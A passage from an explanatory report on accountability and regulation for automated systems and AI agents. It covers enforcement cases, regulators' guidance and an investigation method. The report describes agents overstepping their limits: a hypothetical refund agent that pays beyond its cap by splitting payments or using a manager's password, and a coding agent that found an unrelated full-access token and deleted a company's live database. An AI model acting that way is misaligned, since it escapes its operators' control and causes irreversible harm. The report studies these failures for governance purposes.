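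Other approvers have no such excuse. A finance manager who gets one large payment a day, sees the supporting documents and can refuse it without consequences has real control. Abarca also had real control, and could have asked SABIS for an updated confirmation or advised the board to wait. Excusing every approver would make approval gates pointless, because nobody would have a reason to look carefully.

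Many cases involve failures by both an individual and the company. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while its safety driver was streaming a television programme on a phone. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation, while prosecutors brought no charges against Uber. The driver could have watched the road, but Uber had reduced the number of people in each car from two to one and disabled the car's built-in emergency braking during automated driving. People are known to be bad at watching a machine that almost never fails.

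To tell these cases apart, safety investigators sometimes apply a substitution test by asking whether another competent person in the same position would probably have done the same thing. The retailer could measure this by slipping 100 requests with mismatched account numbers into the clerks' normal work, at both busy and quiet times, and secretly blocking the payments. If the clerks caught 95 of them, a colleague who had approved an obvious mismatch would need to explain why. If they caught only 20, the gate would not be working, and the retailer would need to question whoever designed it or set the workload.

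The test does not show whether clerks feel free to refuse. To find out, the retailer would have to check how often clerks reject requests and what happens to those who do. A clerk whose manager complained about every delayed refund had less power than the "reject" button suggests. If the clerk had also warned that 30 seconds was too short, the manager who received the warning would be mainly responsible.

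## How did regulators judge automated systems that failed before AI agents?

Between 2013 and 2024, regulators settled three cases over automated systems that did things nobody had approved: a broker's trading program, a bank's order system and a pharmacy chain's facial recognition. In each, the regulator acted against the company for weak controls and did not have to prove that anyone meant to cause harm. Because the companies settled, no court tested the regulators' findings.

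### Knight Capital's forgotten code

In 2012 Knight Capital accounted for about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. One of its programs, SMARS, split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. SMARS contained a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. Power Peg had relied on a counter to stop it once an order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not test whether Power Peg still worked.

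The US Securities and Exchange Commission's order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) explains how this old code started running again. In late July 2012, Knight installed new code that reused the switch for Power Peg. A technician forgot to copy the new code to one of eight servers. No colleague checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a check.

On 1 August, before the market opened, Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails containing the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. When trading began, customers' orders activated Power Peg on the eighth server. Without its counter, Power Peg kept sending orders after the customers' orders were filled. Staff tried to fix the problem while SMARS was still connected to the market. They removed the new code from the other seven servers,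 which activated Power Peg there too. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to 4 million trades, and Knight lost more than $460 million.

The SEC applied its market access rule (15c3-5), which covers brokers that trade directly on exchanges. A broker must have controls "reasonably designed" to stop erroneous or duplicate orders, and orders that would exceed a preset credit or capital limit. It must also describe its controls in writing and review them regularly, and its chief executive must certify every year that they comply. The SEC found that Knight had been in breach since at least July 2011, a year before the faulty release, so Knight would have been breaking the rule even if the technician had remembered the eighth server.

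Nobody at Knight intended to send the orders, but the SEC found that Knight had "willfully" broken the rule. In American securities law, a willful violation requires only that a person knows what they are doing, not that they know it is against the rules. Knight's chief executive had also signed a certificate that mentioned "processes" for complying with the rule but did not state that the controls complied. The SEC accepted that this was a drafting error the chief executive had not noticed, but treated it as a breach.

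Knight paid a $12 million penalty, about 2.6% of its loss, and had to hire an independent consultant to review its controls. It neither admitted nor denied the findings. The SEC said this was its first enforcement action under the rule.

### Citigroup's 711 warnings

On 2 May 2022 a trader at Citigroup's London-based broker, Citigroup Global Markets, wanted to sell a basket of shares worth $58 million. The trader typed 58 million into the order system's box for the number of units of a share index instead of the box for the basket's value. Each unit was worth about $7,700, so the order came to $444 billion.

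The trader checked the size of the order in a single field. A data feed was down, so the system had multiplied the 58 million units by a default price of −1, and the field displayed −58,000,000, which looked right. A pop-up then listed 711 warnings, of which only the top 18 were visible without scrolling. Some were hard blocks, which a trader cannot override. Most were soft blocks, and the trader dismissed all of those with one click. A final window displayed a total of about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

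The hard blocks had stopped $248 billion of the order. Citigroup's trading algorithm rejected another $7 billion and began to sell the remaining $189 billion in small portions. Further controls suspended $163 billion of that. The trader noticed the mistake and cancelled the order after about 14 minutes. By then the algorithm had sold $1.4 billion of shares, and a broad index of European shares had briefly fallen to just over 4% below its previous close. Citigroup lost $48 million.

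The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which polices conduct in British financial markets, and the Prudential Regulation Authority both fined Citigroup. Both regulators require firms that use trading algorithms to have suitable limits and to prevent erroneous orders. The main failure was that the London desk had no hard block on the total value of a basket. Such a block would have cancelled the whole order. Citigroup's New York desk had had one since 2013, but the London desk only got one 11 days after the incident.

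Intent affected the size of the fine but not whether Citigroup had broken the rules. The FCA rates breaches on five levels of seriousness, and a deliberate or reckless breach is likely to rate higher. It accepted that Citigroup's breaches "were committed negligently or inadvertently", but still put them at level 4 because of the serious weaknesses in the bank's controls and the risk to markets. The starting figure at that level was £72.1 million, which was 15% of the £480.8 million in revenue that the desks using the order system had earned since 2013. The FCA took off 45% after considering matters such as Citigroup's repairs and the PRA's planned penalty, then took 30% off the remainder because Citigroup settled, which left £27.8 million. The PRA fined Citigroup £33.9 million. 11KBW (2024), a barristers' chambers, describes this as the PRA's first action under its algorithmic trading rules.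 The combined fine was £61.6 million, according to Foot Anstey's *Enforcement Watch*.

### Rite Aid's false matches

From 2012 to 2020, the American pharmacy chain Rite Aid used facial recognition in hundreds of shops. The software compared shoppers' faces with a database of people Rite Aid suspected of shoplifting or other misconduct, and alerted staff when it found a match. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) alleged that many matches were wrong and that staff had searched innocent customers, accused them in front of their families or called the police. In one five-day period, the software produced over 900 alerts for a single image in more than 130 shops, according to the FTC. Manatt's *FTC Bans Rite Aid From Using AI Facial Recognition* recounts that staff searched an 11-year-old girl and called the police about a Black woman whom the software had matched to an image of "a white lady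 with blonde hair".

The FTC relied on section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans unfair business practices, because it had no special rule for facial recognition. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial harm that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that its benefits do not outweigh. This test does not require intent. An FTC official called Rite Aid's conduct "reckless", but the agency's case was that Rite Aid had failed to take reasonable measures against foreseeable harm. The company had used poor-quality images, trained staff badly and never checked how often the alerts were right.

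Rite Aid settled in December 2023 without admitting or denying the allegations. It said it "fundamentally" disagreed with them and had used facial recognition in only "a limited number of stores" (Axios, *Rite Aid faces 5-year facial recognition ban*, 2023).

The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024) bans Rite Aid from using facial recognition in its shops for five years. Rite Aid also had to delete the images it had collected and any models built from them. If it uses a similar surveillance system that the ban does not cover, such as voice recognition, it must:

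- test the system before use and at least once a year, in conditions like those in its shops
- train staff to judge whether an alert is wrong, and warn them that people tend to trust automated results
- record what staff do about each alert and whether they found it to be wrong
- give the board a written assessment of the risks every year
- stop using the system if it creates a risk of substantial harm that Rite Aid cannot promptly remove.

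The order lasts for 20 years and requires the chief executive to certify compliance every year. It does not include a fine. The FTC had sued under a section of the Act that, since a Supreme Court decision in 2021, allows it to obtain injunctions but not money.

### What the regulators asked

The regulators applied different rules but asked similar questions. They asked whether the company had set a limit, whether the limit blocked an action or only produced a warning, and whether an alert reached someone who could act on it. They also asked whether the company had tested the system and could have foreseen the failure.

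Knight's unwanted shares piled up in an account with a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected that limit to the software that sent orders. Its main monitoring screen did not display the limits, so staff had to remember them. Citigroup's hard block on individual shares did work, but only above $2 billion, and the bank later lowered it to $250 million. Another Citigroup control suspended trading in a share after a 5% price move. Staff had raised that threshold to 15% in March 2020, when the pandemic made markets volatile, and nobody had reviewed it since. Rite Aid told staff to keep acting on alerts after the false matches had become apparent. The court's order now requires Rite Aid to remove, at least once a month, any image that has produced two or more wrong results, which is closer to a hard limit.

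The furniture retailer's £200 instruction would look weak under these questions, because it did not block a payment or alert anyone when the agent ignored it.

Alerts are of little use if the people who receive them do not recognise what they mean. At Citigroup, the team that normally watched the bank's own trades was on leave. The team covering for it received 284 alerts about very large orders and did not pass them on. Its members were phoning other desks and checking the news to find out why the market was falling. A third team's software filtered out 226 of 234 notices of suspended orders. That team emailed a warning 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the order, got no reply and followed up four hours later. At Knight, senior staff saw the position growing as soon as the market opened, but the firm had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect the system.

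Citigroup had tested its controls only one system at a time, and the PRA criticised it for never following an order through all the systems. Such a test might have revealed what would happen to a huge order after a trader dismissed the soft blocks.

Both financial firms also had earlier warnings. In October 2011 one of Knight's trading desks mistakenly used test data in live trading and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system but did not ask whether its other systems could send erroneous orders. The SEC criticised it for preventing only "the exact problem at hand". At Citigroup, internal auditors reported in August 2020 that nobody monitored traders' overrides of soft blocks, and warned that erroneous orders might disrupt the market. The PRA wrote to firms that month about the importance of hard and soft blocks on large trades. In early 2021 a software bug switched off Citigroup's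 check for duplicate orders. Nobody noticed for four months, until the bank sent an exchange over a million orders for one company's shares in May, at about 600 a second.

Firms can reasonably complain that regulators judge them with hindsight, because after an accident it is easy to name the control that would have prevented it. Citigroup had fixed most of the problems its auditors identified, and an outside consultant had confirmed some of its progress. But it could hardly argue that a block on the whole basket was an unusual idea, because its own New York desk had used one for nine years. Knight's compliance staff reviewed its controls in 2011 and concluded that they satisfied the rule. Their mistake was to check that existing controls worked without considering what would happen if SMARS itself malfunctioned.

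### Where the comparison with agents weakens

These systems were easier to control than an agent. Knight's router followed fixed code, and Citigroup's algorithm sold what the trader had told it to sell. Rite Aid's software produced alerts, but employees searched the customers.

A hard block works well on a fixed program, which has no other way to proceed, but an agent may try something else when its request is refused. If the furniture retailer blocks refunds over £200, the agent could still pay £2,000 as ten refunds of £200, send the customer a voucher, or use a manager's password. The market access rule guards against this kind of splitting by requiring limits on the total as well as checks on individual orders. To prevent the other two workarounds, the retailer would have to restrict every way the agent can spend money.

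Testing is also less conclusive for agents. If Knight had retested Power Peg in 2005, it would probably have found the fault, because the code would have failed in the same way each time. An agent may handle the same request correctly one day and wrongly the next. If the retailer runs 300 realistic test refunds and the agent makes no mistakes, the retailer can be about 95% confident that the error rate is below 1%, but at 10,000 refunds a month that still allows for almost 100 mistakes a month. Rite Aid's order is the most useful precedent for testing because it requires the company to measure how often the system is wrong and to repeat the test. However, its minimum of one test a year would not be enough for an agent whose vendor changes the model every few weeks.

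A company may also be unable to predict which steps an agent will take. The SEC expected Knight to have a control at the last point before orders reached the market, which would have caught bad orders whatever their cause. It did not expect Knight to predict that Power Peg would restart. The retailer can do the same for payments, because it can foresee that an agent might overpay even if it cannot foresee why. This is harder for an agent with wide access to files, email and other companies' websites, because its actions do not all pass through one point and no single numerical limit can contain the damage.

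Finally, Knight and Citigroup were subject to detailed rules written for automated trading, which don't apply to most companies that use agents. Section 5 of the FTC Act covers far more American businesses, including the retailer's American website, but it protects consumers. It would be relevant if the refund agent charged strangers' cards. If the agent instead paid $900,000 in refunds that nobody was owed, only the retailer would lose money, and the FTC would have no obvious reason to intervene.

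## What do regulators now require of companies that use agents?

Few binding rules mention AI agents. American and British regulators mostly apply laws that predate agents, and add guidance about testing, limits, supervision and records. The European Union has written detailed duties for high-risk AI systems, but has postponed them until at least December 2027. For now, a furniture retailer has to work out its duties for a refund agent mainly from general consumer law.

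### An agent as a tool

On 25 September 2026 Andrew Ferguson, chair of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), spoke at a Reuters event about who is accountable for autonomous agents. Ferguson said that "if someone tells a tool to do something, and the tool does it", nobody would ask what to do about the tool. Zweifel-Keegan reports in *A view from DC*, a column for the privacy professionals' association IAPP, that Ferguson also criticised people who describe agents as if they were human. Ferguson saw this as an attempt to shield companies from liability for outcomes they had caused.

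Ferguson said the FTC should first use its existing powers, and Congress should consider new laws only if product liability and consumer protection law prove inadequate. This was consistent with his testimony to Congress in April, when he said the FTC would pursue deceptive claims about AI and fraud that uses it, but should not become a general regulator of the technology (Koenig, 2026, *Chair Says FTC Shouldn't Be 'All-Purpose AI Regulator'*).

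The comparison with a tool works best when the agent follows its instructions. If a retailer tells its agent to refuse every refund and the agent does so, the retailer is responsible. Ferguson's example does not cover an agent that departs from its instructions, such as the one that paid £2,000 for a sofa when its limit was £200. In that case, the cause might lie with the retailer, the vendor or the developer. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, reports that the White House wants lawsuits rather than new rules to keep AI safe, but that experts doubt American law covers agents that go rogue.

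### Deception and unfairness

Section 5 of the FTC Act bans deceptive and unfair business practices. The FTC does not have to prove intent for either.

A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably about something material, meaning something likely to affect what they do. Suppose the retailer's American website promises that "a member of staff checks every refund decision", but the agent decides alone. Customers might well accept a refusal because they think a person has checked it. The retailer would be deceiving them even if its marketing team honestly believed the promise.

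In a policy statement on AI proposed in August 2026, the FTC accepts that incorrect output does not necessarily break section 5 (summarised in Holland & Knight, 2026). A company may still deceive consumers if it misrepresents how often its system is wrong, or if the errors occur because it chose to design the system for aims that users would not expect. The retailer is probably not deceiving customers just because its refund agent occasionally misreads an order date, but it probably is if it presents the agent as a neutral helper after instructing it to talk customers out of valid claims.

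The unfairness test, which the FTC used against Rite Aid, requires substantial harm that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that benefits do not outweigh. A stranger whose card the refund agent wrongly charged could not have avoided the charge. Small losses can add up to substantial harm. If the agent took $3 from each of 100,000 cards, the total would be $300,000. The retailer's argument that quick automated refunds benefit its customers would be weak if a cheap check of account numbers would have prevented the charges without slowing refunds.

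### When the toolmaker is responsible

Ferguson has been reluctant to use these tests against companies whose customers misuse their products. In September 2024 the FTC filed a complaint against Rytr, which sold an AI writing assistant. Mondaq's *The FTC enters new chapter in its approach to artificial intelligence* quotes the allegation that the assistant wrote detailed reviews containing "specific, often material details that have no relation to the user's input". Some users could then post thousands of fake reviews.

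Ferguson, then an ordinary commissioner, dissented from the settlement. He argued that unfairness requires proof of substantial harm that people could not avoid, and that the FTC was punishing a developer because other people might use a general-purpose tool to deceive. He said this would exceed the agency's powers and discourage innovation. Under Ferguson's leadership, the FTC set the Rytr order aside at the end of 2025 without a request from Rytr. Mondaq found only one or two similar reversals in the previous two decades.

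The Rytr dissent and the September remarks both place responsibility on the person who uses the tool. But unlike Rytr's customers, who chose to post fake reviews, a retailer whose agent charges a stranger's card did not choose to make that charge. A vendor that sold the retailer a faulty agent could not defend itself by blaming customer misuse.

Courts have also held toolmakers liable when the harm was real and the company knew about it. In *FTC v. Neovi* (2010), the Ninth Circuit considered a website that let users create and send cheques without properly verifying that they controlled the bank account. Fraudsters used it heavily, and the company froze accounts that had produced cheques worth more than $400 million. Neovi argued that its users had committed the fraud, but the court held that the company's own conduct was unfair because it had created and delivered the cheques despite having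 good reason to expect the harm. A vendor that keeps selling agents it knows ignore spending limits would be in a position closer to Neovi's than to Rytr's.

### Does the FTC require logs?

Zweifel-Keegan quotes Ferguson as saying that "audit trails tell the real story" and infers a "de facto federal standard". On that view, companies will need logs that cannot be altered and that show who authorised a task, which permissions the agent had and which limits applied.

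Other commentators have drawn similar lessons. In *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi*, Brinsa (2026) expects responsibility to fall on the people who designed the instructions, granted the authority and controlled the evidence. In *Why AI Agent Liability Follows The Instruction*, written for a company that sells AI training, Hennis (2026) focuses on whoever gave the instruction.

These are predictions about enforcement, and Ferguson did not announce a duty to keep logs. Section 5 does not mention logs, and a speech cannot add a requirement to it. The FTC has required detailed record-keeping from individual companies, such as Rite Aid, but only through orders that bind those companies.

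The prediction is still sensible advice. The FTC can demand documents when it investigates, and it has already opened an inquiry into OpenAI, Anthropic and the evaluator METR. If the retailer claimed that it had capped refunds at $200 and the agent had bypassed the cap, investigators would want evidence that the cap was in the system's settings on the day of the payment. Without a record of those settings, the retailer would have to ask investigators to trust its account.

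### Britain's existing laws

The four British regulators in the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF) are the CMA, the FCA, the Information Commission (data protection) and Ofcom (communications and online safety). On 30 October they published a joint statement about personal agents, which shop, book and send emails for an individual. The DRCF's *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026) says the statement covers the regulators' current work, their plans to cooperate and how existing law applies to these agents.

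The regulators followed it on 16 November with a letter to ministers that set out what they expect of companies launching personal agents (DRCF, 2026). Loosemore (2026), in *Latest Agentic Score*, quotes their complaint that companies' engagement "has not been consistently early or open across the relevant regulators". Loosemore welcomes the letter but criticises the government for having no published position on agents that use public services on citizens' behalf, where a mistake could do far more harm than an unwanted purchase.

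Both documents are based on the principle, also in the DRCF's March paper, that an agent's autonomy does not reduce a company's legal responsibilities. A&O Shearman's *DRCF paper on the future of agentic AI* lists transparency, fairness, accountability and consumer outcomes among the obligations that still apply.

The DRCF paper also distinguishes five levels of autonomy. A well-known academic scale with the same number of levels, by Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, shows why such distinctions matter for supervision. It defines each level by what is left for the user to do:

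1. As an operator, the user directs the work and the agent helps on request.
2. As a collaborator, the user shares the planning and the work with the agent.
3. As a consultant, the user gives advice and preferences while the agent takes the lead.
4. As an approver, the user is involved only when the agent needs permission or gets stuck.
5. As an observer, the user can watch the agent and switch it off.

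The furniture retailer's staff thought they were approvers for any refund over £200, but they were observers, because nothing stopped the agent from paying larger refunds without their approval. The retailer would have the same duties to its customers at either level, but as observers its staff would need good alerts and a quick way to switch the agent off.

### What British regulators expect in practice

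The CMA has given the most practical advice, in guidance on agents and consumer law that it published in March 2026 and revised in October. The guidance is not legally binding, according to RPC's *CMA guidance on complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026), but companies must follow the consumer law it explains. Since April 2025, the CMA has not needed to go to court to fine companies that breach that law.

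In the March version, the CMA told businesses to test an agent before using it and, if they bought it, to check that the supplier has trained it properly. Businesses should tell customers that they are dealing with AI if that might affect the customers' decisions. Once the agent is running, businesses should monitor it and act quickly if it starts breaking the rules, especially if it deals with many people or with vulnerable customers.

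The CMA gives the example of an agent that processes refunds. The business should design the agent to respect customers' legal rights over faulty goods and changes of mind, as well as any more generous terms in its contracts. Someone with suitable experience should regularly review the agent's exchanges with customers and check that it applies the right time limits and amounts. If the agent repeatedly fails to apply an extended returns policy, the business should promptly correct the agent's instructions or the surrounding process.

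The CMA asks for a "human in the loop". In its examples, a person regularly reviews what the agent has done, which is less demanding than approving each action in advance. The chance of catching a mistake depends heavily on how much that person reviews. Suppose the retailer's agent wrongly refuses 2% of 10,000 refund requests a month, or 200 customers. A reviewer who reads 50 conversations chosen at random has a 64% chance of seeing at least one wrongful refusal (1 − 0.98⁵⁰). With 200 conversations, the chance is about 98%. A retailer that reads only the conversations customers complain about would miss the wrongful refusals of customers who believed the agent and so didn't complain.

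Vendors of personal agents owe similar duties to their users. On 24 November, the day Meta launched its Muse assistant in Britain, the CMA (2026) said that consumer law applies to it. Meta must give users clear information before they sign up and while they use the product, must not leave out anything important, and must offer fair terms. This limits how far a vendor can rely on the standard clause that makes users responsible for whatever their agent does. If an advert suggests that people can let an agent shop unattended, a term that requires them to check every purchase might be unfair, and the advert might be misleading.

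Financial companies face additional rules. The FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), published on 23 November, sets out its expectations for agents in financial services and is addressed to technology providers and social media platforms as well as financial firms. O'Hanlon's *FCA says consumer control is vital for agentic AI* (2026) reports that the regulator wants agents to have clear limits and has given examples of good and poor practice. The FCA's Consumer Duty already requires authorised firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. A bank whose agent moved a customer's savings into an unsuitable account could therefore be in breach of the duty even if the customer had agreed to use the agent. The bank would also have a named senior manager responsible for that area. A technology company without FCA authorisation may need it if its agent starts payments from customers'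 bank accounts or arranges investments.

If an agent makes a decision with legal or similarly significant effects on someone, and no person is meaningfully involved, data protection law requires the organisation to tell the individual about it and let them put their case, get a human to intervene and contest the result. A decision about a small refund would probably not have such effects, but refusing a loan would. A clerk who approves one of the agent's decisions every 30 seconds without seeing the file is unlikely to count as meaningful human involvement.

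### The EU's rules for high-risk systems

The EU's AI Act turns much of this advice into law, but only for systems it classes as high-risk. These include AI used to select job applicants, judge a person's creditworthiness or control critical infrastructure, and AI that serves as a safety component in products such as lifts. If the furniture retailer used an agent to rank applicants for warehouse jobs in Germany, that agent would normally be high-risk, but an ordinary refund agent normally would not.

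Article 14 requires the vendor to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, notice when it is malfunctioning, interpret its output, disregard or reverse its decisions, and stop it safely. The design must also help them stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too much. The amount of oversight must match the system's risks, autonomy and context.

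Article 26 sets out what the deployer has to do:

- **Oversight.** The retailer must assign it to people who have the necessary competence, training and authority. A junior recruiter who is not allowed to overrule the ranking would not satisfy this.
- **Monitoring.** The retailer must follow the vendor's instructions and watch how the system performs. If it has reason to think that the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and inform the vendor and the authorities. It must report a serious incident immediately, starting with the vendor.
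- **Logs.** The retailer must keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, as far as it controls them.
- **Notice.** The retailer must tell its workers and their representatives before it uses such a system at work, and tell applicants that it uses one to help decide about them.

A company that breaches these duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For small companies, the limit is the lower of the two.

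The logging duty is of limited help in tracing an unauthorised action. Vendors must design logs that help people identify risks and monitor the system, but the Act does not expressly require a record of who granted each permission or raised a limit. A company could therefore comply and still be unable to reconstruct the chain of approvals. Keeping logs for six months may also not be long enough, because an agent's mistake can go unnoticed for months and a lawsuit can begin years later.

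Under Article 25, a company that changes a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on the vendor's duties as well. With a general-purpose agent, an employee can make that change in one sentence. Suppose a vendor sells the retailer an office assistant meant for emails and spreadsheets, and a manager asks it to rank job applicants. The retailer might then have to produce technical documentation and assess whether a product it did not build complies with the Act, so it would be wise to block such requests or at least log them.

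These duties were due to start applying in August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, an amendment that took effect on 27 July, delayed them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, 2026). The European Commission had argued that the technical standards companies needed were not ready. An article on AIhub calls the delay and the withdrawal of the AI Liability Directive a "regulatory retreat" at a time when companies are adopting agents faster.

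Other European laws still apply despite the delay. A rejected job applicant can already rely on discrimination law, and the EU's data protection regulation generally restricts important decisions made without human involvement. But until the end of 2027, employers will have no specific duty to appoint a competent overseer and keep the logs, which would have made an applicant's claim easier to prove.

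### Guidance that companies may ignore, at some risk

Singapore's framework for agentic AI, which IMDA published in January 2026, is voluntary and has four parts: assess and limit the risks before deployment, make people meaningfully accountable, use technical controls throughout the agent's life, and help users act responsibly. Under the second part, IMDA suggests requiring approval for actions that are high-stakes or hard to reverse, such as payments and permanent deletions, and for behaviour that is unusual for the agent. It also advises companies to check whether the people who approve actions are still paying attention. The furniture retailer could do this with the test of mismatched account numbers, and could ask for fewer approvals if clerks were approving requests without checking them.

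American brokers receive similar guidance in addition to binding rules. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) regulates them under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission. In its *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report*, published in December 2025, FINRA warns that AI agents may act without human approval or go beyond what the user intended, and that their long chains of steps can be hard to trace afterwards. It suggests that firms monitor which systems and data an agent can reach, decide where a person must be involved, track the agent's actions and restrict what it can do.

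The report creates no new obligations, but FINRA's Rule 3110 already requires every broker to have a supervisory system reasonably designed to achieve compliance with securities law. The rule applies whatever technology the firm uses. If an agent bought shares for a client who had asked only for research, FINRA could ask how the firm supervised it. A broker that had ignored FINRA's suggestions would need to explain what it had done instead. Brokers must also keep many of their business records for three or six years, much longer than the EU's minimum for AI logs.

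In May 2026 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and agencies in allied countries published joint guidance on adopting agents. The agencies treat agents mainly as a security risk. They advise companies to begin with low-risk tasks, give agents only the access they need, monitor them continuously and keep people in charge of high-impact actions. Until security practices mature, companies should assume an agent may behave unexpectedly, and should prioritise containment and the ability to reverse mistakes over efficiency.

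That assumption could matter in court, because a company accused of negligence may argue that nobody could have foreseen what its agent did. The claimant can now answer that several governments' security agencies had told companies to expect agents to behave unexpectedly. The guidance makes it harder to defend giving a new agent unrestricted access to a live database with no separate backup. It does not prove that the company was careless, since a general warning is little help in judging which precautions a small retailer could afford.

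### The White House accord

The American government has also asked for commitments from the companies that build AI. On 29 September 2026 leading companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary promises to President Trump. According to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. Companies that only use these firms' agents, such as retailers, made no commitments under the accord.

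Zweifel-Keegan argues that the FTC can enforce commitments like these. A good precedent is Privacy Shield, a scheme that American companies could join from 2016 to receive personal data from the EU. Joining was voluntary, but the FTC brought cases against companies that publicly claimed to follow the scheme's rules and did not, on the basis that they were deceiving consumers.

The argument is weaker for the accord because its minimum standards are still to come, whereas companies in Privacy Shield had to publish a commitment to a detailed set of rules. Missing a deadline would not by itself show that a promise was misleading when the company made it. The FTC would have a better case against a company that kept telling customers it had an independent auditor when it had none.

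The FTC would also have to show that the promise was material. Someone who uses a free chatbot to plan dinners may never have heard of the accord. A much better example would be a small business that chose one vendor's agent over another's because of its outside audits. The FTC can protect small businesses as well as individuals.

Even a successful FTC case might have limited effect, because the agency generally cannot fine a company for a first deceptive statement of this kind. It can obtain an order and seek penalties if the company breaks it. State attorneys general could act under their own consumer laws, some of which allow penalties for a first violation. Both federal and state cases depend on the company having said something specific enough to be false, which gives cautious lawyers a reason to keep public promises vague.

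### Legal force and evidence

| Instrument | Legal force | Who must act | Evidence to have ready |
|---|---|---|---|
| **FTC Act, section 5** | Binding now | Most businesses that deal with American consumers, including vendors | Proof that claims about the agent are true; tests and precautions against foreseeable harm |
| **UK consumer law and CMA guidance** | Law binding; guidance not | Businesses that sell to consumers or offer them agents | Test results, regular reviews of the agent's decisions, dates of corrections |
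| **UK financial rules and FCA expectations** | Rules binding on authorised firms | Financial firms; some technology providers may need authorisation | The agent's limits, customer outcomes, the manager responsible |
| **UK data protection law** | Binding now | Organisations that automate significant decisions about people | Notices to individuals, a working route to human review |
| **EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26** | Binding from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 | Vendors and deployers of high-risk systems | Design for oversight, trained overseers with authority, monitoring, at least six months of logs |
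| **Singapore's agentic AI framework** | Voluntary | Organisations that build or deploy agents | Risk assessment, approval points, checks that human oversight works |
| **FINRA's rules and 2026 report** | Rules binding; report creates no new duties | American brokers | A supervisory system that covers agents, records of their actions |
| **CISA and allied guidance** | Voluntary | Organisations that adopt agents | Narrow permissions, monitoring, a way to contain and reverse mistakes |
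| **White House accord** | Voluntary; false claims about compliance may be deceptive | Six AI and technology companies | An internal safety team and an outside auditor by 31 December 2026 |

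## How does an investigation trace an unapproved action to a failed control?

After an agent does something nobody approved, investigators have to work out which control should have prevented it and who was responsible for that control. The deletion of a database at PocketOS in April 2026 is a useful case because four companies played a part and two of them published detailed accounts that partly conflict.

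PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. On 24 April, the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted PocketOS's live database in nine seconds while working on something else. Railway, a cloud provider, hosted the database.

There is no generally accepted standard for investigating agents, but the questions that regulators asked about Knight Capital and Citigroup suggest an order:

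1. **Fix the act and the time.** Find the exact command, what it changed and when it ran.
2. **Identify the agent.** Record the model, the product's settings, the credentials the agent used and every instruction it had received, including any that the vendor added.
3. **Find the approvals.** Different people may have approved the agent's deployment, its access and the act itself.
4. **Compare permitted scope with intended scope.** List what the credentials allowed and what their owner wanted them for.
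5. **Check how each limit worked.** Software may have enforced it, or it may have existed only as words in a prompt.
6. **Follow the alerts.** Establish who received each one, when, and what they did about it.
7. **Ask who could have stopped the agent.** Work out how long they had.
8. **Test the backups.** Restore data from them instead of trusting that they work.

### The command and the key

The act is easy to establish because PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, published the command the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. It was a single request to delete one volume (a unit of storage), sent to Railway's API, the interface other software uses to give Railway instructions.

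Crane writes that the agent was doing a routine task in staging, a test copy of the product, when it came across login details that did not match. It deleted the volume to fix the problem, but the volume held the production database, which customers were using.

To send the request, the agent needed a token, a digital key that proves the sender has permission. It found one in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created that token to add and remove web domains.

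Railway's account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, explains that the API treated the request like any other with a valid token. An investigator might therefore be unable to tell from Railway's log alone whether a person, a script or an agent had sent it. They would also need Cursor's record of the session, which should contain the agent's instructions and the search that turned up the token.

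PocketOS had approved the use of Cursor, and somebody there had created and stored the token. Nobody approved the deletion. Crane does not mention whether Cursor's settings required it to ask before running commands, and a lot depends on this:

- If PocketOS had turned the question off, it had chosen to work without an approval gate. Anysphere's terms put the risk of unreviewed code on the customer.
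- If the question was on and Cursor ran the command anyway, the product failed.
- If a question appeared and somebody clicked "yes", an approval exists, and the investigator has to find out what that person could see.

### What the token allowed

PocketOS wanted the token for changing domains, but the token gave access to everything in the company's Railway account. Crane says that Railway's setup process did not warn of this, and that PocketOS would never have stored the token if it had known.

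The two accounts conflict over whether PocketOS could have chosen a weaker token. Crane says Railway does not let customers restrict tokens by operation, environment or resource. Abdelwahab lists narrower types, including one that covers a single project and can be limited to one environment, such as staging. He concedes that Railway's process didn't make the right choice obvious and that the easiest path produced a token with too much access.

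Both are partly right. A token that worked only in staging would have prevented this deletion. But as Abdelwahab describes them, the narrower tokens mostly limit where a key works, not what it can do there. If PocketOS needed a production token to change domains on its live service, that token might still have been able to delete the production database. An investigator could settle this in an afternoon by creating one token of each type and trying to delete a dummy volume with each.

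Nobody gave the agent this token. When it was blocked, it went looking for another credential, much like the refund agent that used a manager's password to pay more than £200. Brinsa's argument that the agent broke its written rules but never exceeded the access it had been given is therefore too simple.

### Limits in software and limits in words

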